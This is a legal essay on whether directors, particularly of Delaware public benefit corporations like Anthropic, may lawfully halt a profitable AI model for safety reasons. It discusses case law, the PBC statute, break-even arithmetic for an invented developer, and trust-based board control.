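James McRitchie, a stockholder of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, argued that serving stockholders could require the company to give up profit. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and such investors spread their money across the whole market, so their wealth depends more on the economy than on Meta. If Meta earned more by harming teenagers' mental health or spreading false claims about vaccines, and everyone else bore the cost, its typical stockholder could end up poorer. McRitchie concluded that the directors had a duty to avoid such harm. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, with about $67.6 billion in Meta shares, had a conflict of interest because he gained when Meta profited by harming the economy.

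In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as owners of that one company, whatever else the stockholders own. He relied partly on *Revlon* (1986), in which a cosmetics company's directors had favoured one bidder because it promised to support the price of the company's notes, a form of debt. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a board may look after other groups if doing so benefits stockholders in some rationally related way, but not once it is auctioning the company to the highest bidder. Directors who halt a model during a cash sale of the company would therefore have much less room to cite the public's interest.

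Laster accepted that directors may consider harm to the wider economy as a threat to their own company, and he called McRitchie's account of the existing law a caricature. He wrote that a company that keeps doing serious damage can become a pariah, and that directors "can and should consider those issues" when they judge its long-term value. But he did not permit them to treat preventing public harm as a goal in itself.

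CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees with the result but objects that Laster's language goes too far. It argues that boards already accommodate diversified investors, for instance by adopting governance practices that big funds like even when the directors would prefer others, and should also be free to avoid harming those funds' other holdings. On this view, directors whose largest stockholders are index funds could halt a model partly because a disaster would hurt the other companies the funds own. This is a reasonable argument about what courts would tolerate, but Laster's reasoning gives it little support as a statement of directors' duties.

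Laster's opinion describes two ways to make halting a profitable product legally safer. First, a company can write a limit into its charter. Laster drafted sample clauses that would bind directors to protect diversified investors, and an AI developer could adopt one that barred it from selling models with specified dangerous abilities. The second way is narrower because it applies only when selling the model would be illegal. Delaware directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, even when the fine is smaller than the gain, so they would have to stop selling the model regardless of the cost.

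### When a halt pays for itself

Many halts need no special permission, because an accident would cost the company money too. The invented company's 90-day halt costs $540 million. Suppose an accident would cost the company $40 billion in damages, fines and lost customers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the break-even point:

$540 million ÷ $40 billion = 1.35%

The halt pays for itself if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 1.35 percentage points, for example from 2% to 0.5%. This reduction matters more than the total risk. The benefit may last for years if engineers repair the model during the 90 days, but if the company puts the same model back on sale, the halt prevents only the accidents that would have happened in those three months.

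If the directors think the halt removes a 1% chance of a $40 billion accident, the expected saving is $400 million, which is $140 million less than the halt costs. A court would probably still protect them, because nobody can estimate a risk like this to within a third of a percentage point, and the calculation leaves out staff, customers and regulators. Companies also pay more than the expected loss whenever they buy insurance, since insurers could not otherwise stay in business. The accident would destroy 40% of this company's value, and directors can sensibly pay extra to avoid that.

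*McRitchie* arguably makes caution easier for directors to defend. An investor with shares in a thousand companies may not mind if one of them takes a large gamble, because the others cushion the loss. But under Laster's rule, directors must think about the one company they serve.

A different board might record in its minutes that the halt is right even though it will cost stockholders $540 million and bring them nothing in return. These directors may be careful, honest and free of conflicts, but their minutes are the best evidence the plaintiff could have. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors meant to serve the company, and these directors have written that they did not. The plaintiff would call that bad faith. The directors could correctly reply that none of the four cases ended with a director paying damages for an act of conscience. However, no court in those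 cases approved a decision that directors admitted would sacrifice stockholders' interests.

Inventing a business reason would be worse, because it would add a pretext. Sensible directors would ask before the vote what the company would gain from the halt, and record the answer they believe.

### Harm that falls only on outsiders

The break-even point changes if the company would not pay for all the damage. Stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so the invented company's owners can lose at most $100 billion. The table shows how much the $540 million halt would have to reduce the risk to be justified, both when only the owners' losses count and when the victims' losses count too.

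| What the halt might prevent | Total harm | Stockholders' loss | Break-even for stockholders | Break-even with victims included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accident the company pays for in full | $40 billion | $40 billion | 1.35% | 1.35% |
| A disaster that bankrupts the company | $500 billion | $100 billion | 0.54% | 0.108% |
| Fraud that nobody traces to the model | $20 billion | None | No reduction is enough | 2.7% |

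A halt to prevent the disaster is easier to justify in law than one to prevent the fraud, although in the second row the company would pay for only a fifth of the harm. If a halt removes a 0.3% chance of the disaster, stockholders lose on average, though society as a whole gains. But no judge could confidently say that the true chance was 0.3% rather than 0.6%, and a board can rationally want the company to survive.

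The hard case is fraud in which criminals use the model to write convincing letters to pensioners, no victim can tell which model they used, and the company loses neither lawsuits nor customers. Directors who want to halt the model can usually find an honest business reason: somebody may trace the letters later, employees may already know, or legislators may punish the whole industry. If the directors sincerely believe that none of these risks is real and halt the model out of conscience alone, Delaware's cases do not clearly protect them.

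The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published its *Principles of Corporate Governance* in 1994. Section 2.01 allows a corporation to take account of ethical considerations that people reasonably regard as appropriate to responsible business, and to devote a reasonable amount of money to public welfare, even if neither increases profit. The Principles do not bind Delaware's courts, and it is unclear whether $540 million would count as a reasonable amount.

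### A legal rule or an unenforceable one

Scholars have argued for decades about whether directors must pursue stockholder value. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in articles that Laster quotes that directors must make stockholders' welfare their sole end, within the limits of their legal discretion, and may help others only as a means to it. In a passage that Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* reprints, he wrote that companies may still raise wages or give to charity, because boards can justify this as producing more profit in the long run. He stressed these limits because he thought that pretending the law protects the public more than it does distracts people from regulation, which would protect them better.

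On the other side, Lynn Stout argued in 2008 that law schools should stop teaching *Dodge* because judges rarely enforce its famous sentence. Einer Elhauge had argued in 2005 that the business judgment rule in effect lets managers sacrifice some profit in the public interest, because a court that accepts any plausible business reason cannot distinguish such a sacrifice from a strategy to increase profit.

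Rhee also disputes the rule's history. He counted citations of *Dodge* from 1919 to 2019 and found that courts had never relied on it much, while law reviews took it up only after 1980. He concludes that the duty to put stockholders first did not exist in American law until then. Laster disagrees. He cites judges who described directors as fiduciaries for stockholders as early as the nineteenth century, and quotes Merrick Dodd, the best-known academic critic of the idea, conceding in 1932 that this was the traditional view. Laster is more persuasive on whom directors served. But he also notes that the early courts concentrated on the misuse of the company's money, and rulings that stop directors from enriching themselves do not settle whether they may give up revenue to protect people outside the company.

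Much of the disagreement disappears under Laster's distinction between a standard of conduct, which describes what directors ought to do, and a standard of review, which is the test a court applies when somebody sues them. Strine mostly describes the standard of conduct, and Elhauge the standard of review. A lawyer advising a director on their duty will say that a halt must be meant to benefit the company, and the Court of Chancery said much the same about ordinary corporations in July 2026. The lawyer will also say that the director is very unlikely to have to pay damages. Boards need both pieces of advice because most directors want to do their duty, not merely avoid paying damages.

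### Britain and the states that let boards weigh other groups

Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, the British term for stockholders. In doing so, they must have regard to six matters, including long-term consequences, employees, the company's reputation, and its effect on the community and the environment. A British board must therefore consider public safety, but the aim remains the members' benefit unless the company's constitution sets another purpose.

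English judges interfere very little with how directors weigh competing considerations. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in the oil company Shell, asked the High Court for permission to bring a derivative claim against the directors over their climate strategy. Mr Justice Trower refused because the directors had to weigh climate risk against many other considerations, and ClientEarth had not shown that their decision was one no reasonable director could have made. He also doubted that the charity was acting for the benefit of Shell's members as a whole. Although ClientEarth wanted the company to show more restraint, the same judicial reluctance would protect a board that halted a profitable product for safety reasons and was then sued by members who wanted the revenue.

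More than 30 American states, but not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers and communities. Pennsylvania passed the first in 1983, and many others followed as states tried to shield local companies from takeovers.

The wording of the statute matters when a board expects no return from halting a product. Under Pennsylvania law, directors need not treat any one group's interests as dominant. Nevada law lets directors consider the interests of the community and of society, and does not require them to treat the effect on any group as the dominant factor. A Nevada board could record that it halted a model mainly to protect the public, and it would be in a much stronger legal position than a Delaware board that recorded the same reason. These statutes generally give the public no right to sue, so they protect directors who halt a dangerous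 model but do not force anyone to halt one.

### Companies that gave up revenue on principle

Stockholders seem to rarely challenge such decisions in court. In February 2014 CVS, an American pharmacy chain, announced that it would stop selling tobacco, a lawful product that brought in about $2 billion a year. Its chief executive, Larry Merlo, said that cigarettes were inconsistent with the company's purpose. CVS also had a commercial reason, because it wanted more business from hospitals and health insurers.

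The closest precedents for an AI halt came in June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial-recognition software. Amazon barred the police from using its system for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police forces until a national law governed it. All three were ordinary corporations, and their announcements were mainly about civil rights and racial bias. Amazon's board could not say that its stockholders had asked for the ban, since in 2019 fewer than 3% of votes backed a proposal to restrict such sales to governments.

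No stockholder appears to have sued any of the four companies over these decisions. This is only weak evidence that courts cannot enforce the duty to pursue profit, because CVS gave up less than 2% of its revenue and police contracts for facial recognition were a tiny part of the technology companies' sales. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually work for a share of what they recover, so they had little reason to take such a case. They would have far more reason to sue a developer that switched off its main product.

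## Directors' duties in a public benefit corporation

An ordinary Delaware board takes a legal risk if it halts a model purely to protect people unconnected to the company and says so. A public benefit corporation (PBC) removes most of that risk, because its directors must take those people into account. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or soon will be. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, names Warby Parker (eyewear), Lemonade (insurance) and Veeva Systems (software) as examples. All three are far smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known AI companies with this form.

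Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) are in a short subchapter of its corporation statute, *Public Benefit Corporations* (sections 361 to 368). On anything these sections do not cover, a PBC follows the same law as other corporations.

### The stated public benefit

Under section 362, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit for the company to promote. The benefit can be a positive effect on people other than stockholders, or a reduction of negative effects on them. A developer could therefore name preventing AI accidents as its benefit, and a halt would directly promote that benefit.

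Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In the slightly different 2021 wording, quoted by Willison (2026), the company promised "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The present version suits a cautious board better, because a short-term loss of service can serve a long-term benefit. But the company has also promised to develop AI, so a permanent end to all development would be hard to reconcile with the charter. A developer whose stated benefit was to put AI in everyone's hands would have a similar problem with a 90-day withdrawal.

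### The balancing requirement

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. It does not rank or weight the three.

If the invented company were a PBC, its directors would start with the $540 million that the halt costs stockholders and subtract whatever it saves them by avoiding accidents and lawsuits. They would also consider the other people affected, some of whom the halt helps and some of whom it harms. Potential victims of misuse are safer while the model is offline, but a hospital that relies on it and a security team that uses it to find flaws in its own software both lose it for three months. A board that weighed only money against safety would overlook the harm to the hospital. How much the halt serves the company's stated public benefit depends on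 the charter.

### The safe harbor for directors

Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the stated benefit or because the company's conduct affects them.

It then gives directors a safe harbor. When a decision involves the balancing requirement, a director satisfies their fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This wording helps directors a great deal, because they need only show that some sensible person might have halted the model, even if most would not have.

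*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the provision as a business judgment rule in statutory form. Under the ordinary rule, minutes stating that a halt brings stockholders nothing would put a board at legal risk, but in a PBC they would show that the directors knew what they were asking stockholders to give up, which is part of balancing. The directors would still need to record what the public gained.

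The safe harbor mentions only directors, so it does not clearly protect a chief executive who halts a model alone.

### Directors' own stock and exculpation

Under Section 365(c), owning the PBC's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. This largely blocks the argument that directors who own stock, as most start-up directors do, will always favour money over the public. A director with $50 million of the invented company's shares can therefore vote against a halt and still count as disinterested. The provision does not protect the director who holds $200 million of a rival's stock.

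Section 365(c) also provides that, if the directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation and indemnification. An exculpation clause would still protect them from damages, and the company could still pay their legal costs. Founders who wanted to bind future boards tightly could reverse this in the charter by making a failure to balance a breach of the duty of loyalty. Directors would then risk their own money, and some good candidates would presumably refuse to serve.

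### Reports on the public benefit

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least once every two years about the stated benefit and the people the company affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. A charter or bylaw can also require the company to publish the statement and have someone outside check it, but the statute does not require either.

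These statements could become evidence in a dispute over a halt. A board that had adopted "no release of a model that fails our biological weapons tests" as a standard could easily justify withholding such a model, but would find it awkward to explain selling one. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out broader aims under five "pillars", including that developers can deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm and that AI's benefits reach people everywhere. A lawyer could cite the aim of avoiding harm in favour of a halt and the aim of spreading benefits against it.

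### Who may sue

Only stockholders may sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, stock worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%. An ordinary derivative suit has no minimum holding, as Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* points out.

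The difference between listed and unlisted companies is enormous at the size of an AI developer:

| PBC | 2% of its shares | Minimum holding to sue | Minimum as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company, if unlisted | $2 billion | $2 billion | 2% |
| Invented company, listed | $2 billion | $2 million | 0.002% |
| Small listed company worth $60 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | 2% |
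| Anthropic, listed at $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million | about 0.00013% |

The two limits are equal at a market value of $100 million, and the $2 million limit applies to any larger listed company. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The listing lowered the minimum holding for such a suit by a factor of 15,000. Almost any pension fund with a stake now meets it, and a hundred individuals holding $20,000 of shares each could meet it together.

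Section 367 leaves in place the rule in section 327 that a derivative plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the challenged decision. If Anthropic's board decided on the training delay before 19 November, investors who first bought shares that day could not bring a derivative suit over it.

Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using the model cannot bring this kind of suit, though they might have a separate claim for the injury. A charity worried about AI could qualify to sue by buying $2 million of stock before the decision it wants to challenge. Delaware's rules for derivative suits would then require it to represent the other stockholders fairly, and most of them might prefer the revenue.

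Section 367's minimum shareholding applies only to suits that enforce the balancing requirement. A stockholder with ten shares who accuses a director of halting a model to enrich a rival could argue that the suit is an ordinary loyalty claim and therefore exempt from the minimum.

### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park (2026)

For thirteen years, no Delaware judge had explained in a written decision what these duties require. Cook (2026) did so on 29 July in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a case about a company that was short of cash.

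MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, lends money to foreign students at North American universities. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise money by selling shares. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its stock. On 20 January they offered $15 million. The day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million but added a right to convert their debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price that later rose to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The conversion would reduce the other stockholders' stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

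The board approved the outline of the deal on 31 January but kept the right to look for a better one. The two directors whom Tilden Park had chosen did not vote. In February the board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no ties to the funds. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, to search for a less dilutive deal. The plaintiffs later complained that Gordian had not approached obvious investors such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, and that it had turned away a group of stockholders who offered $20 million. The company's lawyer and its chief executive recommended a stockholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock wrote to ask for one, but the committee approved the deal on 28 March without a vote.

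Stockholders who owned nearly 30% of the company sued that August. They accused the committee of breaching its fiduciary duties and the two funds of aiding the breach. They also asked for an injunction but dropped that request at the hearing in April 2026.

#### The duty to get the best price

The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon*, under which directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. Judges review such a sale with "enhanced scrutiny", examining whether the directors' aim and methods were reasonable. This test is stricter than the business judgment rule, which covers everyday decisions, but milder than a full inquiry into fairness. Everyone agreed that the MPower deal would have triggered enhanced scrutiny in an ordinary company.

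Cook treated *Revlon*'s duty to get the best price separately from its closer judicial review of directors' conduct. He held that the duty does not bind directors of a PBC, because they cannot pursue price alone and also balance three interests. He thought the closer review might survive, since selling control tempts the directors of any company to favour themselves. Under the possible test, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a judge might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether the test applies, because the plaintiffs lost under the safe harbor.

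#### Why the safe harbor defeated the suit

The plaintiffs had to allege facts suggesting that the committee did not meet the conditions of section 365(b). They conceded that its members were disinterested. They also conceded having no evidence of gross negligence, so the committee counted as informed under the ordinary standard. Cook considered whether a stricter standard might apply because the company was changing hands, and found that the complaint failed under that standard too. The plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better deal, which concerned the stockholders' money. They alleged nothing about the students, others whom the company affected, or MPower's stated benefit.

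The plaintiffs later argued in a brief that the committee had not balanced anything. Cook replied that plaintiffs cannot use a brief to add allegations to a complaint, and that these allegations had no factual support. He pointed out that the plaintiffs could have demanded the company's records before suing but had chosen not to.

The remaining requirement was that some person of sound judgment could approve the decision. Cook treated this as the test for waste, which a plaintiff can meet only if the company got nothing for what it gave up, but MPower got the cash it urgently needed. He dismissed the suit with prejudice, so the plaintiffs could not file a corrected complaint. He added that he would almost certainly also have dismissed the claim against the committee under the exculpation clause and the 2025 safe harbor for conflicted deals.

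The claim against the funds failed along with the claim against the committee. Exculpation does not protect people who helped the directors, but section 365(b) does, as Cook noted in a footnote. Under that section, the directors are treated as having done their duty, so there is no breach that anyone could have aided. If a stockholder accused an outside safety evaluator of helping a PBC board wrongfully halt a product, the safe harbor would protect the evaluator too.

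### What the ruling means for a halt

In most respects, a product halt is easier to defend than a financing. A halt does not transfer control of the company, so courts would have little reason to apply any form of enhanced scrutiny. The safe harbor also fits a halt better, because it covers decisions that involve the balancing requirement, and giving up revenue to protect the public involves that requirement more plainly than taking an emergency loan does.

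Some features of the case may not recur, however. Having read the opinion, future plaintiffs will ask for the minutes first and draft a complaint that covers all three interests. They are also unlikely to concede that every director was disinterested. The law firm Morrison Foerster observes that the MPower complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to identify the type of company. Cook is also only one trial judge, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree.

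Cook wrote in the opinion that, under enhanced scrutiny, plaintiffs must allege that directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". Morrison Foerster infers that a director might have a defence after considering only one of them. That reading would make a suit over a halt nearly impossible, because the board would always have considered the danger that made it act, but it is probably too generous to directors. A director who looks at one interest has not balanced anything, and Cook was dealing with a complaint that left out two of the three. The firm itself advises boards to consider and document all three.

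A plaintiff could also claim waste, arguing that the company got nothing for its $540 million. In applying the waste test, Cook asked what the company had received in return, and a halt that prevents only untraceable fraud brings it no money. The better answer is that a PBC exists partly to produce its stated benefit, so the company receives something when it achieves that benefit. The wording of section 365(b) supports this, since a person of sound judgment could approve of spending money on the purpose in the charter. Cook did not have to rule on the point.

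The ruling on price affects a halt most directly if the company is for sale. Suppose that, during the 90 days, one bidder offers $120 billion for the invented company and plans to put the model back on sale the next morning, while another offers $112 billion and would finish the safety work first. An ordinary board that had decided to sell for cash would have to take the higher offer unless it doubted the bidder's ability to pay. A PBC board could choose the lower one. According to Morrison Foerster, some lawyers call this feature a "sweet pill" because it defends against buyers who do not share the company's mission. But a court might apply "PBC" enhanced scrutiny to such a sale, so directors who turned down the extra $8 billion should expect a judge to examine their reasons.

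### A suit claiming that the halt ignored stockholders

Suppose testers report that criminals are using the invented company's model to commit untraceable fraud against pensioners. The directors estimate that a 90-day halt would remove a 5% chance of $20 billion in fraud, saving the public an expected $1 billion. They halt the model, and a pension fund that owns $3 million of the company's stock sues.

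The fund easily meets the minimum holding. It must then show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict, or did something that no sensible person would approve. If the minutes include the finance team's $540 million estimate, a summary of the test results and a discussion of the customers who would lose service, the suit should fail. It should fail even if the directors had put the chance at 1%, making the expected saving $200 million. The statute does not require them to show that the public gained more than the stockholders lost, and people of sound judgment often pay more than the expected loss to prevent a serious harm to others.

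The fund's chances improve if nobody asked what the halt would cost. Directors who read a safety report and voted within ten minutes considered the public, but arguably did not inform themselves about the effect on stockholders. That could take them outside the safe harbor, but it would not by itself make them liable. The fund would still have to prove a breach under the ordinary rules, and section 365(c) would keep the exculpation clause in force. The realistic remedy would be an order for the board to reconsider the halt, which would probably come too late.

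A longer halt would be harder to defend. If engineers fixed the problem in March and the board kept the model offline until December without reconsidering, the original minutes would do little to justify the last nine months. The directors would need to show that they had weighed the three interests again as the facts changed.

### A suit claiming that a refusal to halt ignored the public

Now suppose the same board reads the same report but keeps selling the model. It adds a filter that catches some of the fraudulent letters, and records that the model earns the company money and that hospitals depend on it. A stockholder who already holds $2 million worth of shares and cares more about pensioners than dividends then sues.

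This suit should fail too, for the same reasons. The board informed itself about all three interests, the directors' own stock does not make them biased, and some sensible people would have kept selling. The stockholder can lose even after proving that the board gave the public too little weight, because the statute does not specify how much weight the public deserves.

Damages would also be a problem, because the company kept $180 million a month by refusing to halt. Until an accident happens and the company has to pay for it, only outsiders are worse off.

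The stockholder would have the strongest case against a board that refused to discuss the report at all. A judge might then order the directors to do the balancing they had skipped, but they could hold a proper meeting, weigh the three interests and reach the same decision. The law for PBCs therefore permits a halt far more often than it compels one. The board of any corporation, PBC or not, has to stop selling a product if the sale is illegal, and can face an oversight claim if it knowingly ignores signs of disaster.

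### Whether balancing leaves boards unaccountable

Critics object that a board with three goals can justify almost anything. It can cite the public when it halts a product, the stockholders when it refuses to, and the mission when it has simply managed the company badly. Investors can at least compare profit with last year's. Ortutay reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, worries that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" may not even ask the right questions about it. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has criticised giving control of AI companies to guardians who can override investors. He argues that OpenAI's conversion into a PBC in October 2025 did not solve the underlying problem (Fortune, 2026).

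Defenders of the PBC form answer that much of directors' usual accountability remains. Anthropic lists the usual ways of holding directors to account as stockholders' votes, fiduciary duties and pay in shares. Of these, the PBC statute changes only the content of the fiduciary duties. Law firms that advise PBCs also tell boards to keep careful records. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), which reproduces one firm's memo, warns that choosing the form "is not a free pass". Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as giving boards significant protection only if they are disinterested and informed and act with a rational purpose.

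Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, replies differently in Ortutay's article. He says that once a company is listed, analysts and journalists ask it questions, and it answers both because it wants investors' trust and because securities law requires disclosure. That pressure comes mostly from shareholders, who can see a fall in revenue in the quarterly accounts but not a fraud that was prevented. More disclosure could therefore make a board less willing to order a halt, even if it also made the board readier to explain one.

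The criticism is strongest against the claim that the public benefit form protects the public. It is weaker as a complaint on behalf of stockholders, because an ordinary board that gives a business reason already has nearly as much freedom in practice. Stockholders mainly lose the chance to challenge a board that admits it has no business reason. Electing different directors is a more direct remedy than a lawsuit, but it is of limited use at Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the board and the founders control most of the ordinary votes.

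## Trusts and foundations that choose the board

The business judgment rule and the PBC statute protect directors from paying damages over a halt, but stockholders may still be able to vote them out. At the invented company, investors angry about the lost $540 million could elect a new board at the next annual meeting, and the new directors could put the model back on sale the same day.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken the power to choose most or all directors away from ordinary investors. Anthropic gave it to a trust, and OpenAI gave it to the nonprofit that the company grew out of. Only OpenAI's nonprofit also has a general right to stop a model's release.

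### How a purpose trust works

In an ordinary trust, a settlor hands property to trustees, who manage it for beneficiaries, such as the settlor's children. The beneficiaries can sue if the trustees misuse the property. A purpose trust serves an aim and has no named beneficiary, so someone else must be able to sue the trustees. For a charitable trust, that is usually the state's attorney general. For other purpose trusts, Delaware lets the settlor name the enforcers in the trust agreement, and a court can appoint one if the agreement names nobody. The agreement also governs who may amend it, and a settlor who keeps the right to rewrite it, or who is the only person able to enforce it, has given up little power.

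Meta created a Delaware purpose trust to support its Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. In an amendment published by the Oversight Board (2023), Meta commits that its platforms "intend to follow" the panel's individual content decisions, such as whether a post stays up. That commitment is weak, but it applies to specific decisions. Anthropic's trustees have much firmer power over who sits on the company's board and very little over any particular model.

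### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees and that it has tried to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. At the close of a funding round in 2023, Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. According to Anthropic, the trustees' appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined.

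The registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes five classes of common stock for the listed company:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
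| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, through one share | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the board, through one share | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few specified matters | No |

According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the trust can elect four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three seats. Even if every outside investor opposed a halt, they could not remove any director without the support of the founders or the trustees.

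The one exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A halt that divided the founders could therefore give outside investors control of three board seats.

New stock cannot dilute the Class F share, but the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the holding company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms. Investors who disliked a halt could replace only some of the directors each year. Class T has no expiry date, so the trustees would still choose a majority.

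In late October 2026, the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, chairs the trust. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

### How others can overrule the trust

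The trust elects four of the seven directors, but the trustees have full discretion over only three. The fourth is a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the trustees' candidate for that seat or block them from removing the designated director without cause. If it does either, Anthropic's employees vote on the question.

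Daniela Amodei, a founder and the president of Anthropic, sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects nominating committees to consist of independent directors but exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic is one because of the trust's power over the board.

Suppose the three directors whom the trustees choose freely want to halt a model, and the three whom the founders elect want to keep selling it. The designated director then casts the deciding vote. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees may want a replacement, but the committee can object, and the decision then goes to the employees, many of whom own stock that the halt would make less valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which is correct for the designated director's seat.

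The trustees can also lose their majority by leaving a seat empty. One of their four board seats was vacant in October 2026, which left three directors on each side. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive breaks ties under the charter in force before the listing. Dario Amodei would therefore have decided a tied vote on a halt.

A more drastic route is to change or abolish the trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains that Anthropic originally included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. An earlier charter set one threshold at 85% of the general vote, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. In June 2026 Fortune still described a "kill switch" for a supermajority of investors. The charter of autumn 2026 contained no such override,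 and loops infers that any surviving one must be in the trust agreement.

The founders' voting share makes that switch much harder for outside investors to use. If an 85% threshold applied to all general votes in the listed company, investors could not reach it without the founders' 50.1%. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Even with the Class A stock they own, they would have to persuade many large institutions to publicly remove a safeguard.

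### Who can take the trustees to court

Suppose the founders pressed the trustees to remove a director who had voted for a halt, and the trustees gave in. An outside investor who thought this betrayed the trust's purpose would find it hard to sue. The trust agreement requires an investor or group to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and throughout the lawsuit, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own.

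If Class A stock accounted for $1 trillion of the company's $1.5 trillion value, 10% of it would cost $100 billion, which is 50,000 times the $2 million stake that a stockholder needs to enforce the balancing requirement. An investor who first bought shares on 19 November 2026, when trading began, could not meet the one-year condition before November 2027. If a group of investors sued together, a sale by one member could take the group below 10% and end the case.

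Sharma reports that the voting trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement. These are the parties most likely to have taken part in any action an outsider wants to challenge. The trust's purpose is to benefit humanity, but no member of the public can sue over it, and among investors only an enormous fund or a coalition is likely to qualify.

The 10% test also makes a halt safer, because investors who thought the trustees had filled the board with overcautious directors would have just as much trouble suing the trustees. They could still bring an ordinary claim against the directors, since the test applies only to enforcing the trust.

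### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

The registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with the development or release it covers. A board committee on safety and risk, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, helps oversee this work.

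Both decision-makers are officers, so if they halted a model without the board, they would face the same extra legal risk as any chief executive who acts alone.

The policy does give the trustees a direct say in one situation. Management may argue that a model adds little risk because other companies' models already pose similar dangers. Sharma explains that if management relies heavily on this argument to justify going ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Either could hold up a release by refusing. But this power comes from a company policy, which Anthropic has revised before, and it does not apply if management says its own safeguards are good enough.

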